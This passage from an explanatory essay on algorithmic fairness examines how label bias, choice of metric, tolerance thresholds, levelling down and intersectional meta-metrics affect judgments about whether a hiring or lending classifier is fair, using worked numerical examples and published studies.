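In 2016, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian described two worldviews that help sort these assumptions. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, illustrate them with the example of a company that wants to hire good salespeople but cannot observe how well candidates sell, so it relies on CVs, test scores and interviews.

Under "what you see is what you get", these measurements neither help nor harm one group more than another, so measured differences between groups are real. Under structural bias, the measurements distort one group's abilities more than the other's, making the groups look further apart than they are. People who believe in structural bias often also assume "we're all equal", the axiom that the groups have the same underlying abilities.

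Equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity all use the recorded label, so using them means assuming that the label accurately reflects what it is meant to measure (the "what you see is what you get" assumption). Hertweck and colleagues reconstruct a stricter rule for statistical parity from the original argument, under which a decision-maker should enforce statistical parity if and only if measurement is biased and the groups have equal abilities. If the groups' abilities differ, equal selection rates would treat equally able people differently.

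*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) derives both statistical parity and equalized odds from one principle, that a model should not enlarge the real difference between groups. If there is no real difference, selection rates must be equal, which is statistical parity. If the recorded difference is real, equalized odds is enough, because the gap in selection rates then cannot exceed the gap in base rates. Predictive parity allows an arbitrarily large gap in selection rates under either assumption.

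### When the label is wrong

Suppose 20 of the 70 group B applicants labeled "not qualified" were actually qualified, and the classifier selected 4 of those 20. Group A's labels are correct.

| | Group A | Group B, recorded | Group B, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 48 | 24 | 28 |
| False negatives | 12 | 6 | 22 |
| False positives | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| True negatives | 32 | 56 | 40 |
| Base rate | 60% | 30% | 50% |
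| Selection rate | 56% | 38% | 38% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 86% | 63% | 74% |

The classifier's decisions are the same as before, so group B's selection rate stays at 38%. But its true positive rate falls from 80% to 56%, because the classifier selected only 28 of the group's 50 qualified applicants. Equal opportunity held only on the recorded labels, and the employer could not have detected this from the recorded table.

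Group B's true positive rate is below group A's 80% whichever 20 people the recruiters mislabelled. The classifier selected only 14 of the 70, so group B's rate must lie between 24/50 and 38/50, or 48% and 76%.

Neither worldview fits this case. The recorded base rates are 30 points apart and the true ones are 10 points apart, so the labels are biased and the groups also differ. A classifier that selected 80% of group B's truly qualified applicants and 20% of its unqualified ones would select 50 people from the group. The current classifier selects 38, and statistical parity would require 56.

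Correcting labels can make the metric more misleading if the employer corrects them only for the people it selects. Interviews would reveal the 4 mislabelled applicants who were selected, but not the 16 the classifier rejected. The updated record would show 28 qualified people selected and 6 rejected, a true positive rate of 82%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, when the labels of selected people are correct, the recorded rate equals the true rate times the number of people who are actually positive, divided by the number recorded as positive. Here that is 56% × 50/34 = 82%, so group B would appear to do slightly better than group A.

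The measured gap between groups can shrink while the real gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports tests of models that outline regions in images, scored by how well their outlines overlap with the labelled ones. On one dataset, heavier corruption of the labels reduced the measured gap from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap on clean labels rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. Under a different kind of corruption, the measured gap was 8.28 when the true gap was 1.65. An organisation that works to close a measured gap could therefore widen the real one.

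Wrong labels also damage the model that learns from them. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, switched 20% of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative and tested the models on unaltered data. In an income dataset, the gap in true positive rates between men and women grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. Removing every woman from the training data did as much damage. The effect of switching labels was much weaker in datasets where the other features revealed less about a person's group. The test labels came from the original datasets and may themselves contain errors.

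In a lending example with biased labels, Baumann found that most methods for adjusting a trained model's decisions failed to achieve any group fairness criterion, but enforcing statistical parity still worked. This gives statistical parity a practical advantage when labels are unreliable, but it does not establish that equal selection rates are the right target.

### When an accurate label records an injustice

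Suppose instead that group B's labels are correct and only 30 of its applicants are qualified, because fewer of them could afford to take unpaid internships. "We're all equal" is then false of the applicants' present abilities, though it may be true of their innate potential. Hertweck and colleagues distinguish potential from ability by following a person through four stages: innate potential, realised abilities, measurements and the decision. They use "life's bias" for whatever makes groups with equal potential differ in ability, and "measurement bias" for whatever distorts the measurement of those abilities.

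The moral argument for correcting either bias is that applicants are not responsible for it. They do not control a recruiter's mistaken belief about them or choose the circumstances they grow up in, so it seems unfair to disadvantage them for either.

But not every influence on people's abilities is unjust. The philosopher John Rawls accepted some inequalities due to talent and motivation, provided that social class at birth does not influence them and that they benefit the least advantaged. Some philosophers see no injustice in the advantage children get from parents who read them bedtime stories. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about groups A and B and still disagree about statistical parity.

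With this distinction, the rule is to enforce statistical parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. Hertweck and colleagues then argue that even these conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for enforcing parity.

Their counterexample to the "if" involves a severe congenital disorder. Every group has the same innate risk, but discrimination has forced mothers from one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children develop it. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes monthly migraines. A perfect test would send a larger share of mothers from the disadvantaged group for treatment, which violates statistical parity. Yet every child who needs the treatment would get it, and only their mothers would get the migraines. Equalizing the treatment rates would harm at least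 one person and help nobody.

Their counterexample to the "only if" concerns drones that rescue people from a flood. A drone saves more people in the crowded city than in the suburbs, and most of one group lives in the city. A system that maximises lives saved therefore gives that group ten times the other group's chance of rescue. No injustice led people to live where they do, but everyone has an equal claim to be saved. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that fairness calls for statistical parity here, though the system may have to balance it against the number of lives saved.

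The disorder case is convincing, but the drone case is weaker, as its inventors partly concede. A suburban resident from the better-off group has the same poor chance of rescue as their neighbours, and the same complaint. This suggests that the unfairness is between places, and that group membership is only a rough proxy for where people live.

### What the decision does for people

The disorder case, like the cancer drug example, shows that a metric must account for who benefits. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, therefore add a fifth stage, the decision's utility for the person concerned, which is close to the "benefit" in Baumann and colleagues' framework. Weerts and colleagues then work out which assumptions would make statistical parity or equalized odds match a fair distribution.

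| Source of the inequality | Further assumptions | Metric that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust life's bias | Groups have equal potential, and selection benefits everyone | Statistical parity |
| Unjust life's bias | The benefit depends on the true label, and mistakes cost the disadvantaged group more | Equalized odds |
| Measurement bias | True base rates are equal | Statistical parity |
| A model that is less accurate for one group | Labels are sound, and base rates are equal | Equalized odds |
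| The same decision is worth more to one group | Depends on how much more | Neither in general |

Measurement bias rules out every metric that depends on the label, because the label itself is in doubt. Statistical parity does not use the label, but it still requires the assumption that true base rates are equal, which biased data cannot confirm.

Weerts and colleagues also warn that enforcing a metric may not produce the distribution that justified it. Suppose managers' appraisals understate the performance of everyone in a group by about the same amount. A lower cut-off for that group corrects the error. Now suppose a disease is equally common in two groups but often causes no symptoms in one of them. Equal treatment rates would require doctors to treat more people in that group without knowing who is ill. Both cases involve measurement bias and equal true base rates, but statistical parity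 helps only with the appraisals.

The employer faces the same problem. To reach a 56% selection rate in group B, it must interview 18 more of the 62 people it rejected, 22 of whom are truly qualified. Any 18 would meet that target. If the employer can tell who is qualified, all 18 extra interviews go to qualified people and the group's true positive rate rises to 92%. If it picks at random, only about six do, and the true positive rate rises to about 69%.

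### Testing a published result

Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, points out that machine-learning papers state their mathematical assumptions carefully but leave their moral ones implicit, and argues that some fairness results become muddled once someone makes them explicit. One of Cooper's examples is Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*

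Dutta and colleagues argue that equal opportunity reduces accuracy only because the data are less informative about the unprivileged group. In their numerical example, half of each group is qualified, and exam scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Qualified people average 4 in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the unprivileged group. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the unprivileged group, which wrongly reject 2.3% and 6.7% of qualified people. Lowering the unprivileged group's cut-off to 2 equalizes those rates but raises its overall error from 6.7% to 9.1%. If its unqualified members also averaged 0, a cut-off of 2 for both groups would satisfy equal opportunity and be the most accurate.

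Dutta and colleagues prove that such an "ideal" distribution always exists. They also show that if another feature collected about the unprivileged group adds information about the label, it makes the group's qualified and unqualified members easier to tell apart. This reduces the conflict between fairness and accuracy.

Cooper objects that the proposal treats data collection as morally neutral. In the United States, the authorities have long subjected black Americans and other minorities to more surveillance than white Americans. Collecting more data only about the unprivileged group would place the burden of a fairness metric on its members. In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) also argue that researchers doing this kind of work contradict themselves by recognising that past discrimination has corrupted the labels and then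 treating those labels as the truth.

The objection about data collection largely succeeds. The theorem shows when another feature improves accuracy, but it doesn't establish whether collecting that feature is fair. In the current version of their paper, Dutta and colleagues reply that applicants for jobs or loans consent to give more information, and that an organisation can collect it from everyone. Consent counts for less when someone needs the job. Collecting the feature from everyone shares the burden, but it may also make the privileged group easier to classify, so the difference between the groups need not shrink.

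The charge of contradiction fails against this paper. Dutta and colleagues explicitly assume that the recorded labels are true and only the features are biased, and they identify this with "what you see is what you get". These assumptions are consistent, since an exam can measure one group's ability poorly even if later records of the group's performance are accurate. But assuming true labels limits where the result applies. Cooper and Abrams give the example of lenders who marked creditworthy black applicants as likely defaulters. Those labels are wrong, so equal opportunity on them does not ensure equal treatment of people who would repay.

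Cooper recommends that researchers state their moral assumptions and then vary them to see whether the conclusion still holds. The same test works for factual assumptions. If recruiters mislabelled five qualified applicants from group B as unqualified, and the classifier selected one of them, the group's true positive rate is 25/35, or 71%. An employer who reports equal opportunity should be confident that there are fewer than five such mistakes, or say that the conclusion depends on that assumption.

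### Predicting what people deserve

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, propose replacing the suspect label with the decision each person deserves given their actions, efforts or abilities, which they call the desert decision. Nobody can observe it, so they estimate it from three assumptions:

1. Among people with the same relevant characteristics, the deserved decision does not depend on group.
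2. Unfairness runs in one direction. Nobody in the disadvantaged group gets a favourable decision they do not deserve, and nobody in the advantaged group misses one they do deserve.
3. Some recorded characteristic predicts what people deserve but does not affect how unfairness distorts the decision.

Suppose the third assumption holds for the quality of a CV, and employers call back these shares of applicants:

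| | Weaker CV | Stronger CV |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 24% | 48% |
| Advantaged group | 37% | 64% |

In the disadvantaged group, discrimination removes the same fraction of deserved callbacks at both levels of quality. The deserved rate for stronger CVs must therefore be twice that for weaker ones, since the actual rates are 48% and 24%. In the advantaged group, favouritism removes the same fraction of deserved rejections at both levels, so the deserved rejection rates for stronger and weaker CVs must be in the ratio 36 to 63. Only one pair of deserved callback rates meets both conditions: 30% for weaker CVs and 60% for stronger ones. Employers therefore denied the disadvantaged group a fifth of the callbacks it deserved and called back a tenth of the advantaged applicants who deserved rejection.

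Zhang and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious CVs, randomly given black-sounding or white-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the CVs with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with black-sounding names. Zhang and colleagues estimated that 1.6% of the decisions differed from what the applicant deserved, mostly because of discrimination against black-sounding names. They also found signs of much stronger discrimination in some applications for sales jobs.

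The 1.6% figure gives little information about what anyone deserved. Names were assigned at random, with each kind on half the CVs, so the first two assumptions alone imply that the share of unfair decisions is half the gap in callback rates (3.2/2 = 1.6%). That share would be the same for any deserved rate between the two groups' callback rates. The finding about sales jobs depends more on the rest of the method.

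The proposal makes explicit its target and its assumptions about how unfairness distorted the record, both of which most fairness metrics leave out. Readers can then dispute each assumption, and Zhang and colleagues provide ways to test how much the estimates change if one is partly false. The data cannot confirm the assumptions but can refute them, for example if the disadvantaged group has the higher callback rate among people with the same characteristics.

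Desert itself remains largely undefined. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a coin flip would satisfy the first assumption, although it does not reflect what anyone deserves. The estimate starts from employers' actual decisions and removes only the differences between groups. If employers reject good applicants from both groups for not having attended a famous university, the "deserved" decision will also be to reject them. The method also counts work experience towards desert, even if unjust life's bias kept people from getting it. An extension allows the deserved decision to differ by group, but the decision-maker must set the size of that difference in advance.

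### Questions to ask about a label

- What event does the label record, and who recorded it?
- What is the label supposed to measure, and could it do so less accurately for one group? (Researchers call this a question of construct validity.)
- Whose labels are missing or unchecked because of an earlier decision?
- How many wrong labels in one group would change the verdict?
- If the groups really differ, what caused the difference, and was the cause unjust?
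- Does a favourable decision help people whatever their true label, or only some of them?
- What evidence from outside the dataset could show that the label is wrong?

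## Reading the comparison rule: gaps, ratios, thresholds and many groups

An employer with sound labels and a clear target still has to judge from the groups' figures whether a classifier is fair. This requires deciding whether to subtract one rate from another or divide them, how large a gap to accept, and how to summarize the gaps when there are more than two groups. Any of these decisions can reverse the verdict on the same classifier, even though they look technical.

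### Difference or ratio

Suppose a classifier selects 98% of one group and 90% of another. Its impact ratio is 90/98, or 0.92, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. It also rejects 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so people in the second group are five times as likely to be rejected. Both ratios are accurate, so an employer can truthfully report the first while a critic reports the second.

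The difference is 8 percentage points whether one counts selections or rejections, because each rejection rate is 100% minus a selection rate. A ratio depends on which outcome is counted, so using one means deciding whether getting the benefit or missing it is what matters. Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei (2022), in *When the technical is also normative*, describe the same choice in health research, where analysts can count attainment, such as life expectancy, or shortfall, such as years of life lost.

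The two ratios also tend to move in opposite directions as an outcome becomes more or less common. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) illustrates this with two groups who take a test. Each group's scores are normally distributed, and only the pass mark changes.

| | High pass mark | Low pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group fails | 20% | 5% |
| Disadvantaged group fails | 37% | 13% |
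| Ratio of failure rates | 1.85 | 2.60 |
| Ratio of pass rates, as an impact ratio | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Difference | 17 points | 8 points |

The applicants' abilities are the same in both columns, but lowering the pass mark takes an employer from just failing the four-fifths rule to passing it easily. A regulator who compares failure rates will conclude that the same change made the disparity much worse.

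Real data show the same pattern. Between 1990 and 1998, the share of US women over 40 who had mammograms rose from 52.7% to 68.0% among white women and from 45.2% to 60.2% among Hispanic women. The disparity shrank when measured by the ratio of white to Hispanic rates of having a mammogram, which fell from 1.17 to 1.13, but grew when measured by the ratio of Hispanic to white rates of not having one, which rose from 1.16 to 1.24. The difference changed little, from 7.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The US National Center for Health Statistics responded to such conflicts by recommending that analysts always compare adverse outcomes. Scanlan objects that a convention makes reports consistent without making the chosen ratio more informative.

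Scanlan wants to know how strong the forces separating the groups are. Neither ratio works for this on its own, and neither does the difference, which fell from 17 points to 8 when only the pass mark moved. Scanlan prefers to estimate how far apart the underlying distributions are, which in the test example is about half a standard deviation at both pass marks. This estimate is useful for studying causes, but it depends on assuming a shape for the distributions. It also doesn't reflect effects that matter to test takers, since far fewer of them fail with the low pass mark and the disadvantaged group gains more passes per hundred people than the other group.

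The usual argument for ratios is that the same gap matters more when the outcome is rare. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) points out that risks of 51% and 50% give a ratio of about 1.02, a negligible disparity, while a one-point gap between 2% and 1% means one group bears twice the risk. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) notes that comparing differences can favour one of two models even when both perform twice as badly for the worst group as for the best. For example, a model with error rates of 20% and 10% has a gap of 10 points, while a model with error rates of 4% and 2% has a gap of only 2. A defender of differences would reply that the second model is better because far fewer people in the worst group receive a mistaken decision.

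*Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* explains what people who favor relative or absolute measures of inequality have to accept. If everyone's risk doubles, a relative measure stays the same, though the worse-off group's extra risk has doubled. If everyone's risk rises by the same amount, an absolute measure stays the same, though the groups' risks have become proportionally closer. Someone who thinks inequality grew in the first case and shrank in the second needs both measures.

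Rates cannot go below 0% or above 100%, which limits what either rule can detect. If every group's selection rate is at least 80%, the impact ratio cannot fall below 0.8, even if one group faces a 20% chance of rejection and another faces none. When selection rates are low, a rule that tolerates differences of up to 5 points can miss large relative disparities, such as when an employer selects 4% of one group and nobody from another. Researchers often overlook such limits. Contoyannis and colleagues reviewed 40 studies that applied a family of inequality indices to bounded health measures, and only 20 acknowledged that the index's possible range might depend on the average level of health.

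*Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements* warns that analysts can easily present whichever measure best supports their chosen conclusion. Reviews of the field typically recommend reporting both absolute and relative measures, according to *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, yet many studies report only relative ones. An employer can do better still by publishing each group's selection rate, so that readers can calculate any difference or ratio they like.

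### What a tolerance permits

Most organisations accept some gap between groups, so they have to decide how large it can be. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses two standards. An impact ratio below 0.80 fails the four-fifths rule, and a difference of zero in selection rates counts as parity. If group A's selection rate is 56%, group B's must be at least 44.8% to meet the first standard and exactly 56% to meet the second. An employer that selects 50% of group B would therefore pass the four-fifths rule without reaching parity.

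The gap that a ratio threshold allows grows with the selection rate of the most selected group. A threshold of 0.8 allows a gap of 2 percentage points when that rate is 10%, and 18 points when it is 90%. The 18-point gap in the hiring example fails at 56% and 38%, but would pass at 90% and 72%.

A tolerance can be justified on the grounds that gaps arise by chance or that some real inequality is acceptable. Suppose each applicant in two groups of 100 has a 47% probability of selection. The observed rates will still differ by 7 percentage points or more about a third of the time, so it would be unreasonable to treat every 5-point gap as evidence of unfairness. With 10,000 applicants in each group, a 5-point gap would almost never arise by chance, so an employer of that size would have to argue that some real inequality is acceptable.

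Calling a remaining gap acceptable is a moral claim, and a convention such as 0.8 or 5 points doesn't establish it. If each group has 10,000 applicants and 56% of group A get interviews, the four-fifths rule allows up to 1,120 fewer interviews in group B. The employer might argue that closing this gap would require interviewing many people who cannot do the job. The employer should have to make that argument, because it chose the classifier and holds the data, while a rejected applicant usually sees only one decision. A threshold tends to shift this burden, because once the ratio reaches 0.8, the employer can stop explaining and the applicants have to show that something is wrong.

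A threshold also encourages employers to meet it in the easiest way. The employer in the hiring example could raise its impact ratio to 45/56, or 0.80, by interviewing seven more people from group B. It could instead raise the ratio to 38/47, or 0.81, by cutting group A's selections from 56 to 47. The cut would take interviews from nine people in group A, at least one of them qualified, without benefiting anyone in group B.

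### Strict egalitarianism by default

The second option is an example of levelling down, which closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off without benefiting anyone. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that the standard metrics encourage levelling down because they measure only the distance between groups. Raising the worse-off group and lowering the better-off group can therefore improve the metric equally. Only a strict egalitarian, someone who judges a distribution solely by how equal it is, would regard the two as equally good. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that few researchers defend this view and that most adopt it by measuring fairness as a gap, which they call "strict egalitarianism by default".

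Their explanation of how levelling down happens has three steps. First, parity requires equal rates but doesn't set how high they should be. An employer can satisfy statistical parity by interviewing everyone, no one or any equal share of each group. Second, developers set the rate by looking for the most accurate model that satisfies parity. Third, changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least. Some of these are rejections in the worse-off group and others are selections in the better-off group, so the most accurate solution usually changes both, and levelling down can happen without bad intentions or faulty software.

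Mittelstadt and colleagues tested this on standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits. With Fairlearn, they used the Adult dataset, US census records from which a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They enforced equal selection rates, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates in turn. Each time, the toolkit raised the worse-off group's rate and lowered the better-off group's rate. An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360, using German credit data, gave the same result.

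These experiments show that one group lost, but not that nobody benefited from the loss. Moving the nine interviews from group A to group B would also cut group A's selections to 47, but it would raise group B's to 47, so the rates would be equal and nine people would gain the interviews that nine others lost. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not count such a transfer as levelling down, because the gain depends on the loss. They concede that nobody can tell a transfer from levelling down using the usual fairness report, which gives the gap between the groups but not each group's rate.

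Medical screening is their most convincing case. Suppose a model that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among black patients than among white patients. The hospital can reclassify uncertain black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains when further changes would reduce accuracy too much, the hospital could still close it by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. More of their cancers would then go untreated, and no black patient would be better off. A review they cite found a worse result for most fairness methods in computer vision, which narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group.

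Levelling down can also insult the people it is meant to satisfy. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access, because neither group had any public pools, but the closure made plain that the city would rather have no pools than shared ones.

### Minimums, priority and maximin

Political philosophers have proposed several patterns of justice that do not treat equality as the only goal. Baumann and colleagues write three of them in the same notation as the standard metrics, where E[V] is the average benefit among members of a group who have the relevant claim.

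- A minimum for all, which philosophers call sufficientarianism, requires E[V] ≥ t in every group, where t is the level that counts as enough.
- Maximin, as in the cancer drug example, maximises the worst-off group's E[V].
- Priority to the worst off, or prioritarianism, selects the rule with the highest k × E[V] (worst-off group) + E[V] (better-off group), where k is greater than 1.

The table compares four options for the employer, treating every interview as equally beneficial. The minimum is 45%, and k is 2.

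| Option | A selected | B selected | Gap | Minimum met? | Worst-off rate | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present classifier | 56% | 38% | 18 | No | 38% | 132 |
| Cut nine from A | 47% | 38% | 9 | No | 38% | 123 |
| Move nine from A to B | 47% | 47% | 0 | Yes | 47% | 141 |
| Add eighteen to B | 56% | 56% | 0 | Yes | 56% | 168 |

Judged by the gap alone, cutting nine interviews halves the problem. It brings no improvement on the other three patterns, though only the priority score gets worse. Maximin ranks the first two options equally, so it removes the reward for levelling down but doesn't rule it out.

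Equality and its alternatives often give the same result when the number of interviews is fixed. If the employer can hold only 94 interviews and the two groups are of equal size, maximin and priority both give each group 47, as statistical parity does. The results differ when the total can change, or when the same decision helps some people more than others, as in the cancer drug example. This probably explains why equality seems natural in discussions of hiring but perverse in discussions of medical tests, where finding one patient's cancer doesn't prevent finding another's.

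Mittelstadt and colleagues favour minimum rate constraints. The developer sets a lowest acceptable selection rate, true positive rate or precision for every group, then looks for the most accurate model that meets it. They tested this on the Adult data by adjusting each group's cut-off. As the required selection rate rose, the worse-off group's rate climbed until it matched the other group's, then both rose together. Accuracy was typically lower than under an ordinary parity constraint for the same degree of equality.

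All of these patterns still require judgement. The present classifier would pass a 35% minimum, and would still pass if group A's rate rose to 95%. Under maximin applied to selection rates, an employer with no limit on interviews would have to interview everyone, so the rule needs either a limit or a measure of benefit that counts wasted interviews. Priority requires a value for k. For example, selecting 47 people from each group scores higher than selecting 70 from A and 40 from B only if k is above 3.3.

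Combined rules have their own problems. Baumann and colleagues suggest requiring equal benefits while leaving no group worse off than it would be without a fairness rule. This rules out levelling down, but with only 94 interviews it would also rule out moving any from group A to group B, and so treat group A's present share as an entitlement. *Fair Without Leveling Down* combines the ratio between groups with the performance of the worse-off group. In the hiring example, such a score would still improve when group A's rate drops to 47%, because the ratio rises and group B's rate stays the same.

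### In defence of equality

Many egalitarians reply that the levelling-down objection applies to a view that hardly anyone holds. They value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that closing the swimming pools made things better in one respect but much worse overall. This is a good defence of egalitarianism as a philosophy, but a weaker defence of a fairness metric, which has no term for welfare unless somebody adds one.

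A stronger reply is that some advantages are unfair in themselves. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss American colleges that spend far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. Most colleges could not afford to fund every team at the highest level, so equality requires cutting the funding of some men's teams. Similarly, if group A's selection rate for jobs is high because recruiters have favoured its members, lowering it removes a privilege that the people who lose out had no special claim to.

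Inequality can also harm people in ways that don't show up in how much each person receives. Large differences in status can make some people servile and others arrogant, and prevent people from dealing with one another as equals. A minimum rate doesn't prevent this, because group B might get enough interviews by any absolute standard and still see that employers prefer group A.

Levelling down may help the worse-off group later. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry. The county did this in support of those couples, and many gay and lesbian residents understood it that way. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a developer who deliberately worsens a model for the company's largest group of customers, so that the company cannot sell it until it works for everyone. They accept that this could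 be justified, though they doubt that much levelling down in machine learning has any such purpose.

Their argument against using parity to choose a model is therefore strongest when one group can benefit without making the other worse off, and weaker for scarce goods such as interviews and loans from a fixed budget. It does not rule out using parity as a diagnostic, and they themselves call a gap a helpful warning. A reader who sees only a gap needs the rates behind it to check whether either group's rate fell.

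### More than two groups

Comparing only groups A and B can hide which subgroup is disadvantaged. Suppose each group has 50 men and 50 women, and the classifier selects 28 men and 28 women from group A, but 29 men and 9 women from group B. The totals are still 56 and 38, but the whole gap comes from the women in group B, only 18% of whom are selected. Men in group B are selected at a rate of 58%, slightly above the 56% for both men and women in group A. Comparing all the men with all the women gives a gap of 20 percentage points, while the largest gap between any two of the four subgroups is 40 points.

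Researchers call this an intersectional comparison because the subgroups lie where two characteristics intersect. Four subgroups produce 6 pairwise gaps and ten produce 45, so auditors usually want a single score. The rule that turns the subgroups' figures into that score is a meta-metric. *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three steps.

1. Comparison. The auditor compares every subgroup with every other, or each subgroup with the average, using differences or ratios.
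2. Weighting. The auditor may give some gaps more influence than others. This step is optional, but giving every gap the same weight is also a choice.
3. Aggregation. The auditor combines the gaps, for example by adding them up, taking the largest, or counting how many exceed a tolerance.

Most work on intersectional fairness uses the largest gap, usually without discussing alternatives. Monnier and colleagues illustrate what this measure misses by inventing four profiles, each listing true positive rates for four subgroups. The lowest rate is 0.1 and the highest is 0.9 in every profile, so the largest gap is always 0.8. But in one profile three subgroups do equally well and one does very badly, in another the subgroups form two blocks, and in a third the rates are spread out gradually. When they ranked the profiles with four other meta-metrics, they got four different orders. One profile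 came first on one meta-metric and last on another.

A reversal is easy to produce by hand. Take two models with these true positive rates for four subgroups of equal size:

Model X: 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9

Model Y: 0.1, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9

Model X has three pairwise gaps of 0.8 and three of 0, which add up to 2.4. Model Y's gaps are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 2.6, so model X is fairer by the sum of the gaps. Squaring the gaps before adding them gives large gaps more influence. The square root of the sum of squares is √1.92 ≈ 1.39 for model X and √1.36 ≈ 1.17 for model Y, so model Y is fairer by this measure.

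| Meta-metric | Model X | Model Y | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise gap | 0.8 | 0.8 | Tie |
| Sum of pairwise gaps | 2.4 | 2.6 | X |
| Square root of the sum of squared gaps | 1.39 | 1.17 | Y |
| Share of pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 50% | 100% | X |
| Share of pairs with a gap above 0.6 | 50% | 17% | Y |
| Sum of distances from the average | 1.2 | 1.0 | Y |

Changing only the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.6 reverses the verdict. Keeping the sum but measuring distances from the average instead of between pairs also reverses it.

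Replacing model X with model Y is also a case of levelling down. It makes two subgroups much worse off and changes nothing for the other two, yet it counts as an improvement on three of the six meta-metrics. Someone might still prefer model Y because it doesn't single out one subgroup for bad treatment, but that preference needs a defence, since that subgroup's true positive rate is still 0.1.

Monnier and colleagues also tested real models, training seven standard classifiers on the Adult data and measuring true positive rates for ten subgroups defined by sex and race. Each classifier ranked as the fairest on at least one meta-metric. A support vector classifier came first by the largest pairwise gap and last by the number of gaps above a tolerance. Rankings don't show how far apart the models were, and rates for small subgroups are uncertain. But every meta-metric used the same estimated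 rates, so sampling error cannot explain why their rankings differed.

To find out how common such disagreements are, they generated 1,000 random profiles for four subgroups and another 1,000 for eight, and ranked each set with several meta-metrics. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four subgroups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.87 means that two meta-metrics order about one pair of profiles in 15 differently, and 0.49 means about one in four. Real models may not produce profiles like these random ones, so the figures don't predict how often two auditors will disagree. But they suggest that the choice of meta-metric matters more as the number of subgroups grows, and adding one characteristic with two values doubles that number.

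Weighting can have just as large an effect. Suppose the subgroup with the rate of 0.1 in model X makes up 2% of qualified applicants instead of a quarter. If the auditor weights each subgroup's distance from the average by its size, the score falls from 0.30 to 0.03, and the model looks almost perfectly fair. The statistical reason for weighting by size is that estimates for small subgroups are noisy. But small subgroups may also be the most exposed to discrimination, and an auditor concerned about that could give them more weight. An auditor could also give more weight to gaps between people who differ in several characteristics, such as young white men and older non-white women.

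Monnier and colleagues recommend deciding first which pattern of disadvantage would be worst in the given setting. If the main danger is that one subgroup faces a much higher risk of wrongful detention, they suggest counting only large gaps in false positive rates, meaning those above a set tolerance. For widespread differences in income, they suggest adding up all the pairwise gaps in selection rates. They offer these as illustrations, and the first is open to question because the count stays the same however much the large gaps widen. A court that uses it should therefore also look at the highest false positive rate.

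## Judging a metric that does not say what it is for

Researchers often adopt a metric because others have used it, as Putman and colleagues found, so a reader may encounter a metric with no stated purpose. Researchers have tried to judge such metrics by examining their mathematical behaviour, checking whether their results stay consistent when the question is reversed, looking for cases where they give the wrong verdict, and asking whether they measure what they are named for. All four methods can expose real faults, but they also rely on values that their users seldom state.

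### Mathematical behaviour

In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) wanted to describe how metrics behave on any dataset. They listed all 553,270,671 ways to spread 56 people over the eight cells of two confusion matrices, one for each group. They computed six metrics for each arrangement and, treating all arrangements as equally likely, checked how the values change when one label becomes rare (class imbalance) or one group becomes small. The six metrics fall into three pairs, and the metrics within each pair have the same properties.

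| Property | Accuracy equality, statistical parity | Equal opportunity, false positive rate parity | Predictive parity for selected or for rejected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution of values whatever the share of positive labels | No | No | No |
| Same distribution whatever the relative size of the groups | No | Yes | No |
| Many distinct values at every ratio | Yes | No | No |
| Values symmetric around zero | Yes | Yes | No |
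| Same behaviour whichever label is rare | Yes | No | No |
| Same behaviour whichever group is small | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stable chance of a zero gap | Yes | No | No |
| Undefined values | Only if a group is empty | Common with a small group or a rare label | Common with a small group |

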